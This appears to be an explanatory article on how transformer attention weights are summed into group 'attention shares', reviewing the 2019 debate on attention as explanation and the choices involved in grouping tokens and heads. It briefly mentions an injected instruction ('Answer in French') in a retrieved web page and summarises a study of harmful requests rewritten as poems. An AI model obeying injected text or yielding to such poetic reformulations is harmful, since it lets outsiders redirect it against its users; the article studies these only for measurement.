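# Do Grouped Attention Shares Show What a Transformer Computes?

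## How attention weights are produced and added up into shares

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and almost every large language model now uses it, including models that read images as well as text. Its central operation is attention, in which the network draws in content from other tokens while it works on one token. The attention weights are fractions that set how much it draws from each.

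Anyone who can run a model on their own hardware can record these weights. Many analysts sort the tokens into groups, such as the instruction, a retrieved document, an image and the model's own output so far. They then add up the weights for each group and report the total as a percentage, called an attention share. Whether these shares show what the model relied on depends on what the weights multiply and on what else happens in the network.

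### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A token is a small unit of input, such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or, in a model that processes images, one patch of the picture. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The original transformer used 512 numbers per token, and large models can use tens of thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The half of the original transformer that produced the translation had six layers, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96.

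Each layer contains an attention block followed by a feed-forward network (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron). Each of the two computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any point, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Every position in the sequence has its own stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

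Attention moves content between positions, while the feed-forward network runs the same computation on each position separately. Attention weights don't measure any of this feed-forward computation. The network multiplies the position's vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers (2,048 in the original transformer), sets the negative ones to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the starting length. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of this as a lookup, in which each intermediate number responds to some pattern in the stream and adds a matching vector when the pattern is present.

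Every layer adds its output to the same running sum, so a position soon holds more than its own token. By the tenth layer, for example, the stream at a word contains that word, information earlier layers brought in from the words before it, and what the feed-forward networks computed from the combination. A later layer that attends to that position reads all of this, but the analyst counts the attention as going to the one word.

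### One attention head, step by step

An attention block consists of several attention heads running in parallel, eight per layer in the original transformer. Each head has its own attention weights and output. In a language model, a head at a given query position (the position doing the reading) can read from the token at that position and from every earlier token. These are its key tokens, and a mask excludes the later ones.

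The head first computes a score for each key token. It multiplies the residual stream at the query position by a learned matrix to get a query vector, and the stream at each key token by another learned matrix to get a key vector. The score is the dot product of the two vectors (the sum of their entry-by-entry products), divided by the square root of the number of entries in each. The division is meant to help training. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of two 64-entry vectors has a variance of 64, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large would push the next step into a region where the network barely learns.

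That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into fractions. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Writing s(i, j) for the score that query position i gives to key token j, the attention weight is

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, k)), summing over all k ≤ i.

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. They depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. A head therefore can't give zero weight to every token, even when no key token holds useful information. In that case, much of the weight often goes to the first token of the sequence, a so-called attention sink.

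Now the content comes in. A third learned matrix turns the stream at each key token into a value vector, which is what the head can take from that token. The head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight and sums them. Then it multiplies the sum by an output matrix, which brings it back to the length of the residual stream, and adds the result to the stream at the query position. With x(j) for the stream at key token j, and W_V and W_O for the value and output matrices, the whole contribution is

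head output at i = Σ a(i, j) · x(j) · W_V · W_O, summing over all j ≤ i.

(Both formulas leave out layer normalization, a rescaling of the vector that modern models carry out before each block.)

Elhage and colleagues draw two observations from this formulation. First, the heads in a layer are independent, and their outputs add up in the stream. Second, which tokens a head reads from is determined separately from what it takes from them and writes. The query and key matrices produce the attention weights, which describe only which tokens the head reads from. The value and output matrices determine what it takes and writes.

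### A four-token example

Suppose the input has four tokens: a marker that opens the sequence, the instruction "Summarise", and a two-word document, "Rain stopped". The query position is the last token, where the model is about to predict what comes next. One head produces these numbers:

| Key token | Group | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | start token | 1.61 | 5 | 0.5 |
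| Summarise | instruction | 0.69 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Rain | document | 0.69 | 2 | 0.2 |
| stopped | document | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The start token has a share of 0.5, the instruction 0.2, and the document 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

The document's share of 0.3 is the sum of the attention weights that multiply its value vectors in this head, at this position. It does not mean that 30% of the head's output came from the document, because the output also depends on the value vectors themselves. Ferrando and colleagues note that weights alone don't account for the size of the vectors they multiply. If the start token's value vector were all zeros, the output would come entirely from the instruction and the document, but the shares would still be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

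It also doesn't mean that 30% of the prediction depends on the document, because other heads, other layers and the feed-forward networks all add to the same stream. In this example, the stream at the query position starts as the vector for "stopped", so it contains part of the document before any head runs.

We also can't use the 30% figure to predict what would happen without the document. If we block this head from reading the two document tokens and leave the other scores unchanged, the softmax divides by 7 instead of 10. The start token then gets 0.71 and the instruction 0.29. The head produces a different mixture, with weights that again add up to 1, rather than losing 30% of its output.

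### The general formula

A model with 36 layers of 32 heads produces 1,152 such lists of weights for every token it writes. To get a single figure, the analyst adds up the weights on a group's tokens in each list and then averages over the lists. For a token group G,

share(G) = (1 / (L × H × Q)) × Σ a(l, h, i, j),

where the sum runs over L layers l, H heads h, Q query positions i and every key token j in G.

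Published attention shares differ in what they average over, and the same weights can yield quite different figures depending on that choice. *RAVE* (Leng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that read images, averages over all layers and heads but keeps each generated token separate to plot the share as the answer grows. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) also averages over all the generated tokens. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (2026) reports a separate share for each layer.

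Under all of these choices, the shares sum to 1 if the groups form a complete partition, meaning that every key token belongs to exactly one group. This is because the weights over all key tokens sum to 1 for each head, layer and query position, and averaging those sums still gives 1. One group's share can therefore fall only if another's rises.

Because the shares add up to one, a missing share can be found by subtraction. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, therefore plot only the shares of the image and the generated text, and leave out the prompt's. But the fixed total also makes a falling share hard to interpret. In the four-token example, the model might next write a fifth token whose score has an exponential of 2.5. If the head gives the four old tokens the same scores as before, the exponentials now total 12.5, and the document's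 share drops from 0.3 to 0.24. The document's scores and value vectors haven't changed, and its share falls only because the new token raises the total.

Something similar must happen in real models, because the group "generated text" starts out empty and gains a token at every step. Across eight models and four image benchmarks, Sammani and Deligiannis found that the image's share peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declines, while the share of the generated text keeps rising. They also tracked the highest attention to the image in any head, which declined too. This measure has the same problem, since the weights within each head also have to add up to 1. They grant that attention weights may not measure causal contribution directly, and they also test how removing the image partway through the answer affects accuracy.

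The same constraint affects comparisons between models. Leng and colleagues saw the image's share decline in two Qwen models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a default system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", which kept a noticeable share although it has almost nothing to do with the task. Qwen3-VL-4B ran without a system prompt, so that group's share was zero. Attention was therefore divided among the image and three other groups in the first model, but only two other groups in the second.

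### Models where the sum is not 1

In some recent architectures, a head's attention weights over the tokens add up to less than 1. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, gives every head one extra learned score that belongs to no token. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model includes this score in the softmax, then discards the fraction that went to it without scaling the remaining weights back up. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes this as a "skip" option. In the four-token example, an extra score with an exponential of 10 would halve every weight, so the document's share would be 0.15 and the three groups would add up to 0.5. An analyst can count the discarded fraction as its own group or divide each share by the remaining total, but has to say which, because dividing returns the document's share to 0.3.

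In other models, most layers have no attention weights. The Qwen3-Next design, which the later Qwen3.5 family adopted, uses full attention in only every fourth layer, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). The rest are Gated DeltaNet layers, which fold past tokens into a memory of fixed size. A share computed in the ordinary way therefore describes only a quarter of the layers in such a model. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) mathematically reconstructs which tokens contributed most in a Gated DeltaNet layer, but without a softmax, these contributions need not add up to 1.

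### Two published figures

"The model gave 30% of its attention to the image" is a fair paraphrase of a result in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at the carmaker Li Auto, trained models to choose a direction for a car in places such as underground car parks. A model that stated its decision before explaining it gave 30.15% of its attention to the image, 47.27% to the prompt and 22.59% to text it had already generated. A model that reasoned in writing before deciding gave 17.96% to the image and 47.46% to its own text.

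The two models differed in training as well as in the order of their output, and the one that reasoned first had more of its own text to attend to, so their image shares don't establish that the first model relied more on the view of the road. Lin and colleagues trained a third model on both orders and ran it in each, which allows a cleaner comparison. Its image share was 21.50% when it reasoned first and 29.11% when it decided first. Excluding the generated text, the image took 39% of the remaining attention when the model reasoned first and 38% when it decided first, so the smaller share of generated text can account for the whole rise in the image's share. Blacking out the image lowered the probability of the correct decision far more when the model decided first, so the image probably did matter more there, although the attention shares alone did not show this.

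The other figure concerns agents, models that act in an environment step by step. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that while a model writes its next action, nearly 80% of its attention, averaged over all layers and heads, falls on the prompt and the rest on the reasoning it has just written. They acknowledge that this is partly because the prompt is usually much longer than the reasoning. But they argue that length doesn't explain all of it, because more than half of the tokens with the highest attention also come from the prompt. This gives their argument less support than it seems to, because if the prompt makes up nine tenths of the tokens, most tokens picked at random would also come from it.

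Both figures are valid sums, but the 30% may not measure how much the decision depended on the image, and the 80% may not measure how much the action depended on the prompt. Lin and colleagues themselves warn in an appendix that attention weights show where a model looks, "not necessarily what information it uses".

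## Deciding what a share is meant to show

Lin and colleagues distinguish two readings of an attention share in their warning, and there is also a third. The sentence "The model gave 30% of its attention to the document" can describe where the weights went, suggest that the figure correlates with some outcome, such as a wrong answer, or mean that the output depended on the document. An analyst who has recorded only the weights has evidence only for the first of these.

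### Three claims from one figure

*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides data analysis tasks into description, prediction and causal inference. The same division works for attention shares. Suppose a support assistant answers a customer's question from one retrieved document, and the document's share for that answer is 30%.

The descriptive claim is that, while the model wrote the answer, its heads placed an average of 30% of their attention weight on the document's tokens. The recorded weights are enough to support this if the analyst states which tokens belong to the document and which heads, layers and query positions the average covers. Anyone with the model and the prompt can check the figure by repeating the calculation.

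A predictive claim might be that answers with a document share of 30% or less are more likely to be wrong. To test this, the analyst needs many answers marked right or wrong, including some that weren't used to choose the cut-off. The test should use only those. If 40% of the answers at or below the cut-off are wrong, compared with 20% of those above it, the share helps to decide which answers a person should check. The share may predict errors only because of answer length, since a longer answer lowers the document's share and leaves more room for mistakes. The number of tokens in the answer might then predict errors just as well, so the analyst should test that too.

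The causal claim is that the answer depended on the document. To support it, the analyst has to run the model again without the document, or with the heads blocked from reading it, and measure how much the output changes. To claim that the share shows how much the answer depended on the document, the analyst also has to choose a scale, such as the fall in the probability of the original answer, and show over many prompts that larger shares go with larger falls.

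Predictive and causal claims about a share need separate evidence. In an example from Hernán and colleagues, a previous hospital stay may help predict which heart-failure patients will die, but nobody would try to reduce deaths by no longer admitting patients. A low document share could likewise predict errors without causing them, in which case raising the share would not fix them. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found something similar in small language models, where raising the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24% brought no consistent improvement. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that knowing a causal effect also doesn't guarantee useful predictions about individual cases. For example, if right and wrong answers all depend heavily on the document, that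 dependence is real but can't be used to predict which answers are wrong.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about language model interpretability research in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They find that causal claims in this research often rest on correlational evidence. Their example is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. If a pattern of activity in one layer accompanies refusals, a researcher can use it to predict refusal but can't conclude that the layer causes it. If editing that activity changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown an effect on the tested prompts, but other mechanisms may also produce refusal, and the effect may not hold on new prompts. They also distinguish average effects from effects in a single case. Even if removing documents changed half of an assistant's answers, that result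 wouldn't show whether a particular customer's answer was among them.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A share offered as the reason for an output is an explanation, and people can judge it in two ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge wrongly takes for the model's actual reasoning.

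Usefulness doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this system because they would learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted words. But the highlighted text would have played no special part in the model's decisions, so the highlights would support a predictive claim but not a causal one.

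They therefore advise against testing faithfulness with human judgement or correct answers, because both measure what a model ought to do. This rules out a common defence of attention shares. Checking that most of the attention falls on the passage containing the right answer shows only that the share is plausible. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer might point to an irrelevant passage, and this check would count against it.

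### The 2019 dispute

Researchers treated attention weights as explanations for years before anyone tested the practice systematically. The best-known tests came in 2019 and mostly used models much simpler than today's. A typical model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. Each vector also carries information from the surrounding words. A single attention layer then gives every vector a weight, adds up the weighted vectors and passes the sum to a small classifier. Each text has one set of weights, which a researcher can show as a heat map over the words.

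In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models with attention to classify film reviews, news and hospital records, answer questions, and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if the attention weights explained the predictions, those weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the predictions.

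They compared the attention weights with two other measures: the gradient, which estimates how much the output would move if a word's input changed slightly, and the change in the output after deleting the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDB film reviews, the weights had an average τ of 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.30 with the deletions. On posts about hockey and baseball, the figures with gradients were only 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes. Agreement was much higher, at about 0.65 on IMDB, in a model that processed each word separately before the attention layer. They suspected that the LSTM caused the low agreement, because its vectors mix words together while the heat map assigns each vector's weight to one word.

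Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and kept everything else fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the classifier's output within 0.01 of its original value. For one negative review, the original weights concentrated on the word "waste" and the new ones on "was", but the output was 0.01 with either set. The clearest exception was in hospital records, where changing the weights altered the prediction that a patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that almost settle the diagnosis.

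In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding standard. They tested only whether the weights rank the attention layer's input vectors by importance, not how those vectors relate to the original words. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed.

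The results partly favoured attention. Removing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in the main models, which attend to whole sentences at the last step, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision for only about 9–14% of documents, depending on the dataset. This may be partly because several sentences in a document often indicate the same class.

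Serrano and Smith next removed items one at a time from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model that mixed words before the attention layer, ranking by gradient did better than ranking by attention. The number of documents on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number on which the attention ranking did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance, a more moderate conclusion than Jain and Wallace's.

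Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They found the comparison with gradients and deletions convincing but objected to the substituted weights. A trained model computes its weights with parameters learned together with all the others, so weights that a researcher inserts by hand, separately for each text, don't belong to any model that exists. The average IMDB review also has 179 words and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

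Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the simplest, they trained models whose attention weights were always equal. On the two news tasks, these models did almost as well as normal ones, with F1 scores (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of 0.960 against 0.964 and 0.934 against 0.942. They dropped both tasks, because changing the weights could hardly matter in tasks that don't need them. The gap was largest for diabetes, at 0.706 against 0.775. They also trained eight copies of the normal model from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary when nobody deliberately changes them. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those patients less surprising.

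Next, they trained a single adversarial model for each dataset, with the aim of matching the original's predictions while moving its weights as far away as possible. This worked, although the weights could not move as far as when researchers altered them text by text. Finally, they took weights from different sources and fixed them in a simple model that sees each word without its neighbours. If the weights mark useful words, this model should benefit. Its F1 scores were:

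| Source of the fixed weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST (sentences) | IMDB (reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Normal LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The IMDB column supports both sides. The adversarial LSTM classified reviews as well as the normal one, with an F1 score of 0.905, but its weights were a poor guide for the simple model. The normal weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. But an LSTM can predict just as well with weights that emphasize different words, so the weights alone don't establish what its predictions depend on.

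### What the two sides disagreed about

Much of the dispute was about which claim the weights had to support. Jain and Wallace tested a causal claim, that the words with high weights are responsible for the output. They also wanted the explanation to be exclusive, so that no very different set of weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention offers *an* explanation and need not be the only one. Their fixed weights succeeded in another model, which shows that the weights are informative, but this is closer to a predictive claim than a causal one. They conceded a good deal on the causal question, writing that the adversarial models should give pause to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention.

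Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to unstated assumptions. The experiments with substituted weights assume that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, so its explanations should match. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption that two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. Neither assumption is safe. Two models can reach the same answer by different routes, and then two different heat maps could both be right. Removal tests like those of Serrano and Smith assume instead that each part of the input contributes independently. Reading an attention share causally requires this assumption too, because the share adds up the weights of a group's tokens as if each made a separate contribution.

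The choice of task also mattered. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) trained models with equal attention weights on a wider range of tasks. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points on IMDB, but by 41.8 points on SNLI, where the model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first. They concluded that the negative results came from single-text tasks, where attention acts as a simple gate on each word, and that the weights can be interpretable on other tasks.

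The SNLI result is weaker evidence than it looks. In their model, the second sentence reaches the classifier only by influencing the weights on the first. Making the weights equal therefore removes the second sentence's influence, and accuracy drops to about 34%, roughly what guessing among three answers would give. This shows that the model needed its attention layer, but not that a word with twice the weight mattered twice as much. A model can depend on attention even when the weights are a poor measure of what each word contributes. On questions about CNN news articles, equal weights lowered accuracy by 30.8 points, yet Jain and Wallace had found an average τ of only 0.20 between weights and gradients on that task.

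In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) observed that papers often don't state what an attention-based explanation is for. They found that the usual aim is to tell a developer which input tokens mattered most for a prediction, and argued that saliency methods suit this aim better because they are designed to estimate which tokens matter. Gradients, one such method, aren't a perfect standard either, and Jain and Wallace declined to treat them as the truth about a model.

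### From small classifiers to language models

The 2019 figures provide little evidence about how faithful attention is in a current language model. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, reviewed the literature that followed and found few studies of attention as explanation in models with multiple heads. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the debate up to experiments that switch off individual heads. They conclude that looking at attention is a good way to form hypotheses, and that causal claims need an intervention. Their history credits Serrano and Smith with results on the heads of BERT, an early transformer, but Serrano and Smith tested no multi-head model and listed this among their limitations.

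Several of the experiments have no direct counterpart in a transformer. In the 2019 classifiers, everything the model took from the text passed through one final set of weights, so replacing that set tested the whole explanation. A language model has a separate set for every head in every layer, and the residual stream carries information past all of them. Many sets of weights can produce a classifier's single output number, but probably far fewer can preserve a language model's probabilities for tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Counting changed decisions is also less informative when a model generates text, as Serrano and Smith noted, because almost any interference might change a word.

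Attention is the only operation in a transformer that moves content between positions, so the objection that some of the tasks didn't need attention is much weaker here. But, as with SNLI, the fact that a model needs attention doesn't mean that the weights measure importance.

Jain and Wallace found attention more informative when each vector held information about only its own word, and so did Serrano and Smith. Mixing information from other words into the vectors is also a problem in transformers, and probably a worse one, because each layer mixes the tokens further.

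Jacovi and Goldberg expected any explanation to fail a strict yes-or-no test of faithfulness, because it simplifies the model and must go wrong on some inputs. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Evidence on newer models suggests that this is the right question. *ICE* (2026), a method for testing explanations, gives attention win rates between 38% and 96% across seven language models and four tasks. The rate also depends on how the test alters the input. When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters judged whether one sentence follows from another, the rate was 86% with one kind of alteration and 43% with another.

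Another difference is that the 2019 papers ranked single words or sentences, while an attention share adds up a whole group, which could make it more reliable or less. If a document's content has only moved between the document's own tokens, the group total still counts attention to that content correctly, even when the weights on individual words are misleading. If the content has moved into the instruction that follows the document, or into text the model has already written, the attention to it is counted under the wrong group. How well a share supports a causal claim therefore depends partly on where the analyst draws the boundaries between groups.

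## Choosing the groups and computing the shares

An analyst has to choose which heads, layers and query positions to use, sort the tokens into groups, and decide whether to add or average the attention weights within each group. These choices can change which of two groups, such as a document and an instruction, has the larger share.

### Grouping the tokens

The simplest scheme follows the layout of the prompt. Leng and colleagues use four segments: the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), the image, the user's question and the answer so far. These boundaries are easy to find because chat models receive their input in a template with fixed markers at the start and end of each message. An agent's prompt has more segments, such as the definitions of the tools it can call.

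Other schemes don't depend on the layout. Grouping by input type separates image tokens from text. Grouping by syntactic function puts articles and prepositions in one group and punctuation in another. Grouping by author separates text written by the developer, the user, an outside source and the model.

These schemes can place the same token in different groups. Suppose a retrieved web page contains the sentence "Answer in French". Grouping by segment or by author places the sentence with the document, but grouping by function places it with the instructions. The right scheme depends on the claim being tested. Grouping by author suits a claim about whether outsiders can redirect an assistant, while grouping by function suits a claim about whether the model attends to anything phrased as a command.

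### Delimiters, start tokens and tokens with two roles

The template's markers, along with headings and line breaks, need their own rule because they can receive a lot of attention while carrying no information about the task. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, measured attention in Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, while it replied to 200 messages from people describing emotional events. The template received 44.7% of the attention, the start token 34.8%, the text generated so far 14.7% and the user's message only 5.8%. But the template group contained both the chat markers and the system instructions, which told the model to act as a medical assistant and reply in one or two sentences. Because the markers and instructions weren't measured as separate groups, the 44.7% figure doesn't show how much attention went to the instructions.

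The start token should usually have its own group too. It is often an attention sink and would inflate any group that included it. Some analysts leave it out and rescale the other shares to add up to 1. In the figures from Bollepally and colleagues, this would raise the template from 44.7% to 68.6% and the user's message from 5.8% to 8.9%. *ADAPT* (2026), a method for generating images of unusual subjects, moves on to a new prompt once attention to the current one has levelled off. It leaves out the start token because attention to that token stays high throughout and would prevent the switch. If a model has no dedicated start token, the template's first marker may act as the sink, and the analyst should then treat that marker the same way.

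A token can cross the boundary between two groups, because text is split into tokens without regard to the analyst's groups. For example, the full stop at the end of a document and the line break after it may form one token. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), a benchmark for matching idioms across languages, finds the character positions where an idiom and its explanation begin and end in the prompt, then selects the tokens that cover those characters. This is more reliable than searching for the phrase's tokens, because the same word can produce different tokens depending on what comes before it. It still requires a rule for tokens that cross a boundary. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026), which sorts image tokens by what they show, has the same problem with patches that contain parts of two objects. It assigns each patch to the category that covers the largest part of it.

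An analyst can also count a token in both groups. This suits roles that overlap, such as a metaphor that is also part of a request. But if a token with a weight of 0.2 counts twice, the shares add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

### A scheme with 72 numbers

*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate scheme. It compares harmful requests in prose with the same requests rewritten as poems, using the language model Qwen3-14B. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long, so the comparison required a description of the model's attention that had the same size for every prompt. The paper reduces the attention to 72 numbers, one for each combination of three phases of the answer, four clusters of layers and six groups of prompt tokens.

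The phases cover the first 50 tokens of the answer, in runs of 17, 17 and 16. To form the layer clusters, Sorokoletova and colleagues measured how similarly each pair of layers distributed attention on 20 pairs of prompts, then merged similar layers step by step. This produced four clusters of very uneven size: layer 0 alone, layers 1–4, layers 5–6, and layers 7–39. A share for the first cluster therefore covers a single layer, while a share for the last averages over 33 of the model's 40 layers.

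The token groups combine meaning with syntax:

| Group | Tokens | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Figurative | Metaphors and other non-literal language | Language model |
| Harmful payload | The request for harmful output | Language model |
| Technical | Specialist terms | Language model |
| Setup | Remaining text, such as scene-setting | Fixed rule |
| Function word | Articles, prepositions, pronouns and similar words | Fixed rule |
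| Punctuation | Punctuation marks and line breaks | Fixed rule |

A token can belong to several of these six groups, and it counts in each. No group is reserved for the start token or the template's markers, so anyone who copies the scheme has to decide where to put them.

The language models' labels are another source of uncertainty. Sorokoletova and colleagues adjusted the labelling on the 20 pairs of prompts until it fully agreed with human annotations, then applied it to about 2,400 prompts. Full agreement on the pairs used for the adjustment is weak evidence of a low error rate on the rest. They also did not test how broader or narrower groups would change the results.

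For each token, they took the highest weight any of the 40 heads gave it, then averaged these values over the tokens in each group. The 72 numbers are therefore not attention shares and don't add up to 1.

### Grouping the heads

An average over all heads combines heads that do very different things, so some analysts compute shares only for heads with a particular role. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier and the model has just read "Ada" again, the head attends from the second "Ada" to "Lovelace", which helps the model predict it. A retrieval head attends to the relevant passage in a long prompt while the model copies from it. A previous-token head attends mostly to the token just before the query position.

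Researchers usually assign these roles with a score. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) defines a head's induction score as the average weight it gives to the token that followed the earlier occurrence, over many such repetitions in ordinary text. To test for retrieval heads, researchers commonly hide a sentence in a long, unrelated text and ask the model about it. A head's score is how often its highest weight falls on the token the model is about to copy.

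Labelling heads by score still requires a cut-off. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) labelled heads in GPT2-small, which has 144. They started from the roles that earlier researchers had found with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". They then scored all heads again for two roles, previous-token and induction, and gave these labels to any unlabelled heads in the top ten for each. A head can be in the top ten with a weak score, because the cut-off depends only on rank. Yamagiwa and colleagues also replaced one of the three heads on the earlier list of duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated word to its first occurrence, with the head that scored highest in their own test.

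Labels from a narrow test can also leave out most of what a head does. HeadVis, an interactive tool that Anthropic released in May 2026, helps researchers check for this. It plots all of a model's heads by a chosen score, such as the induction score, and shows where each head attends in examples from a broad sample of text. It can break down a single attention score into contributions from features. Features are learned directions in the model's internal vectors that often correspond to a recognisable property, such as "about Zambia".

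Luger and colleagues used the tool on Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier research had found that one head in an early layer helps measure the length of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. In the broader sample, the same head also attended between the parts of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret", and between the parts of years, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776. A share for "line-length heads" would include all three behaviours. Another head was known for choosing the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples where it was most active contained such a question. Luger and colleagues suspect that it plays a more general role, repeating relevant content from earlier in the text.

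One of Luger and colleagues' examples also shows a problem with grouping tokens by syntactic function. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. The weight was high partly because an earlier head had written information about Zambia into the vector at "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The scheme for Qwen3-14B would record the 0.87 as attention to a function word.

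### Behaviours spread across heads

A correct label may still cover only part of a behaviour. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split up the weights of a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, without assuming that each head is a separate unit. Their method writes every weight matrix as a sum of many simple matrices, called subcomponents. It trains them so that the model needs only a few for any given input and removing any combination of the others hardly affects the output.

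A subcomponent can belong to several heads because a layer stores the query matrices of all its heads side by side in one large matrix, and does the same with the key matrices. A subcomponent can therefore detect something in the residual stream and change the queries of many heads at once. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues examined most closely, no query or key subcomponent was confined to one head.

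They tested this with the layer's clearest previous-token head, which places around 60% of its attention on the previous token. Removing one query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in this head and in every other head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any of the other query subcomponents made no noticeable difference. A share computed for the previous-token head alone would leave out this behaviour in other heads. It would also include the remaining 40% of the head's attention, some of which goes to punctuation and line breaks. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that using several heads may let the layer collect more information than one head could read.

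Luger and colleagues, by contrast, knew of no confirmed case in a real large language model where a behaviour was hard to interpret in any single head and became clear only across several. The two findings are compatible because Bushnaq and colleagues studied a much smaller model, and its strongest previous-token head is easy to recognise by itself. Labels for heads can therefore still be useful, but they don't divide the model's attention into separate functions.

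Researchers who select heads by role should use different prompts for selection and analysis. Retrieval heads are selected because they attend to the relevant passage, so a high document share in those heads on the same prompts is partly due to the selection. Another approach is to fit a coefficient for each head to measured effects.

### Adding or averaging over tokens

Suppose a prompt consists of a start token, a 10-token instruction and a 100-token document, and the model has written five tokens of its answer. At the last of these five tokens, the weights averaged over all heads and layers are:

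| Group | Tokens | Sum | Mean per token | Share without start token | Share divided by portion of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 | – | – |
| Instruction | 10 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.30 | 3.5 |
| Document | 100 | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.60 | 0.7 |
| Answer so far | 5 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 2.3 |

The document's total share is 0.30 and the instruction's is 0.15, but the instruction receives more attention per token (0.015, compared with 0.003 for the document). Leaving out the start token doubles the other three shares but keeps their order.

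The last column corrects for length by dividing each group's share of the remaining attention by its share of the remaining tokens. The instruction makes up 10 of the 115 remaining tokens, or 8.7%, and receives 30% of the attention, so its value is about 3.5. A value of 1 would mean that the group received the same attention as if every token had equal weight. This measure always ranks the groups in the same order as the mean per token, because both divide by the number of tokens. On either measure, the instruction's value is five times the document's.

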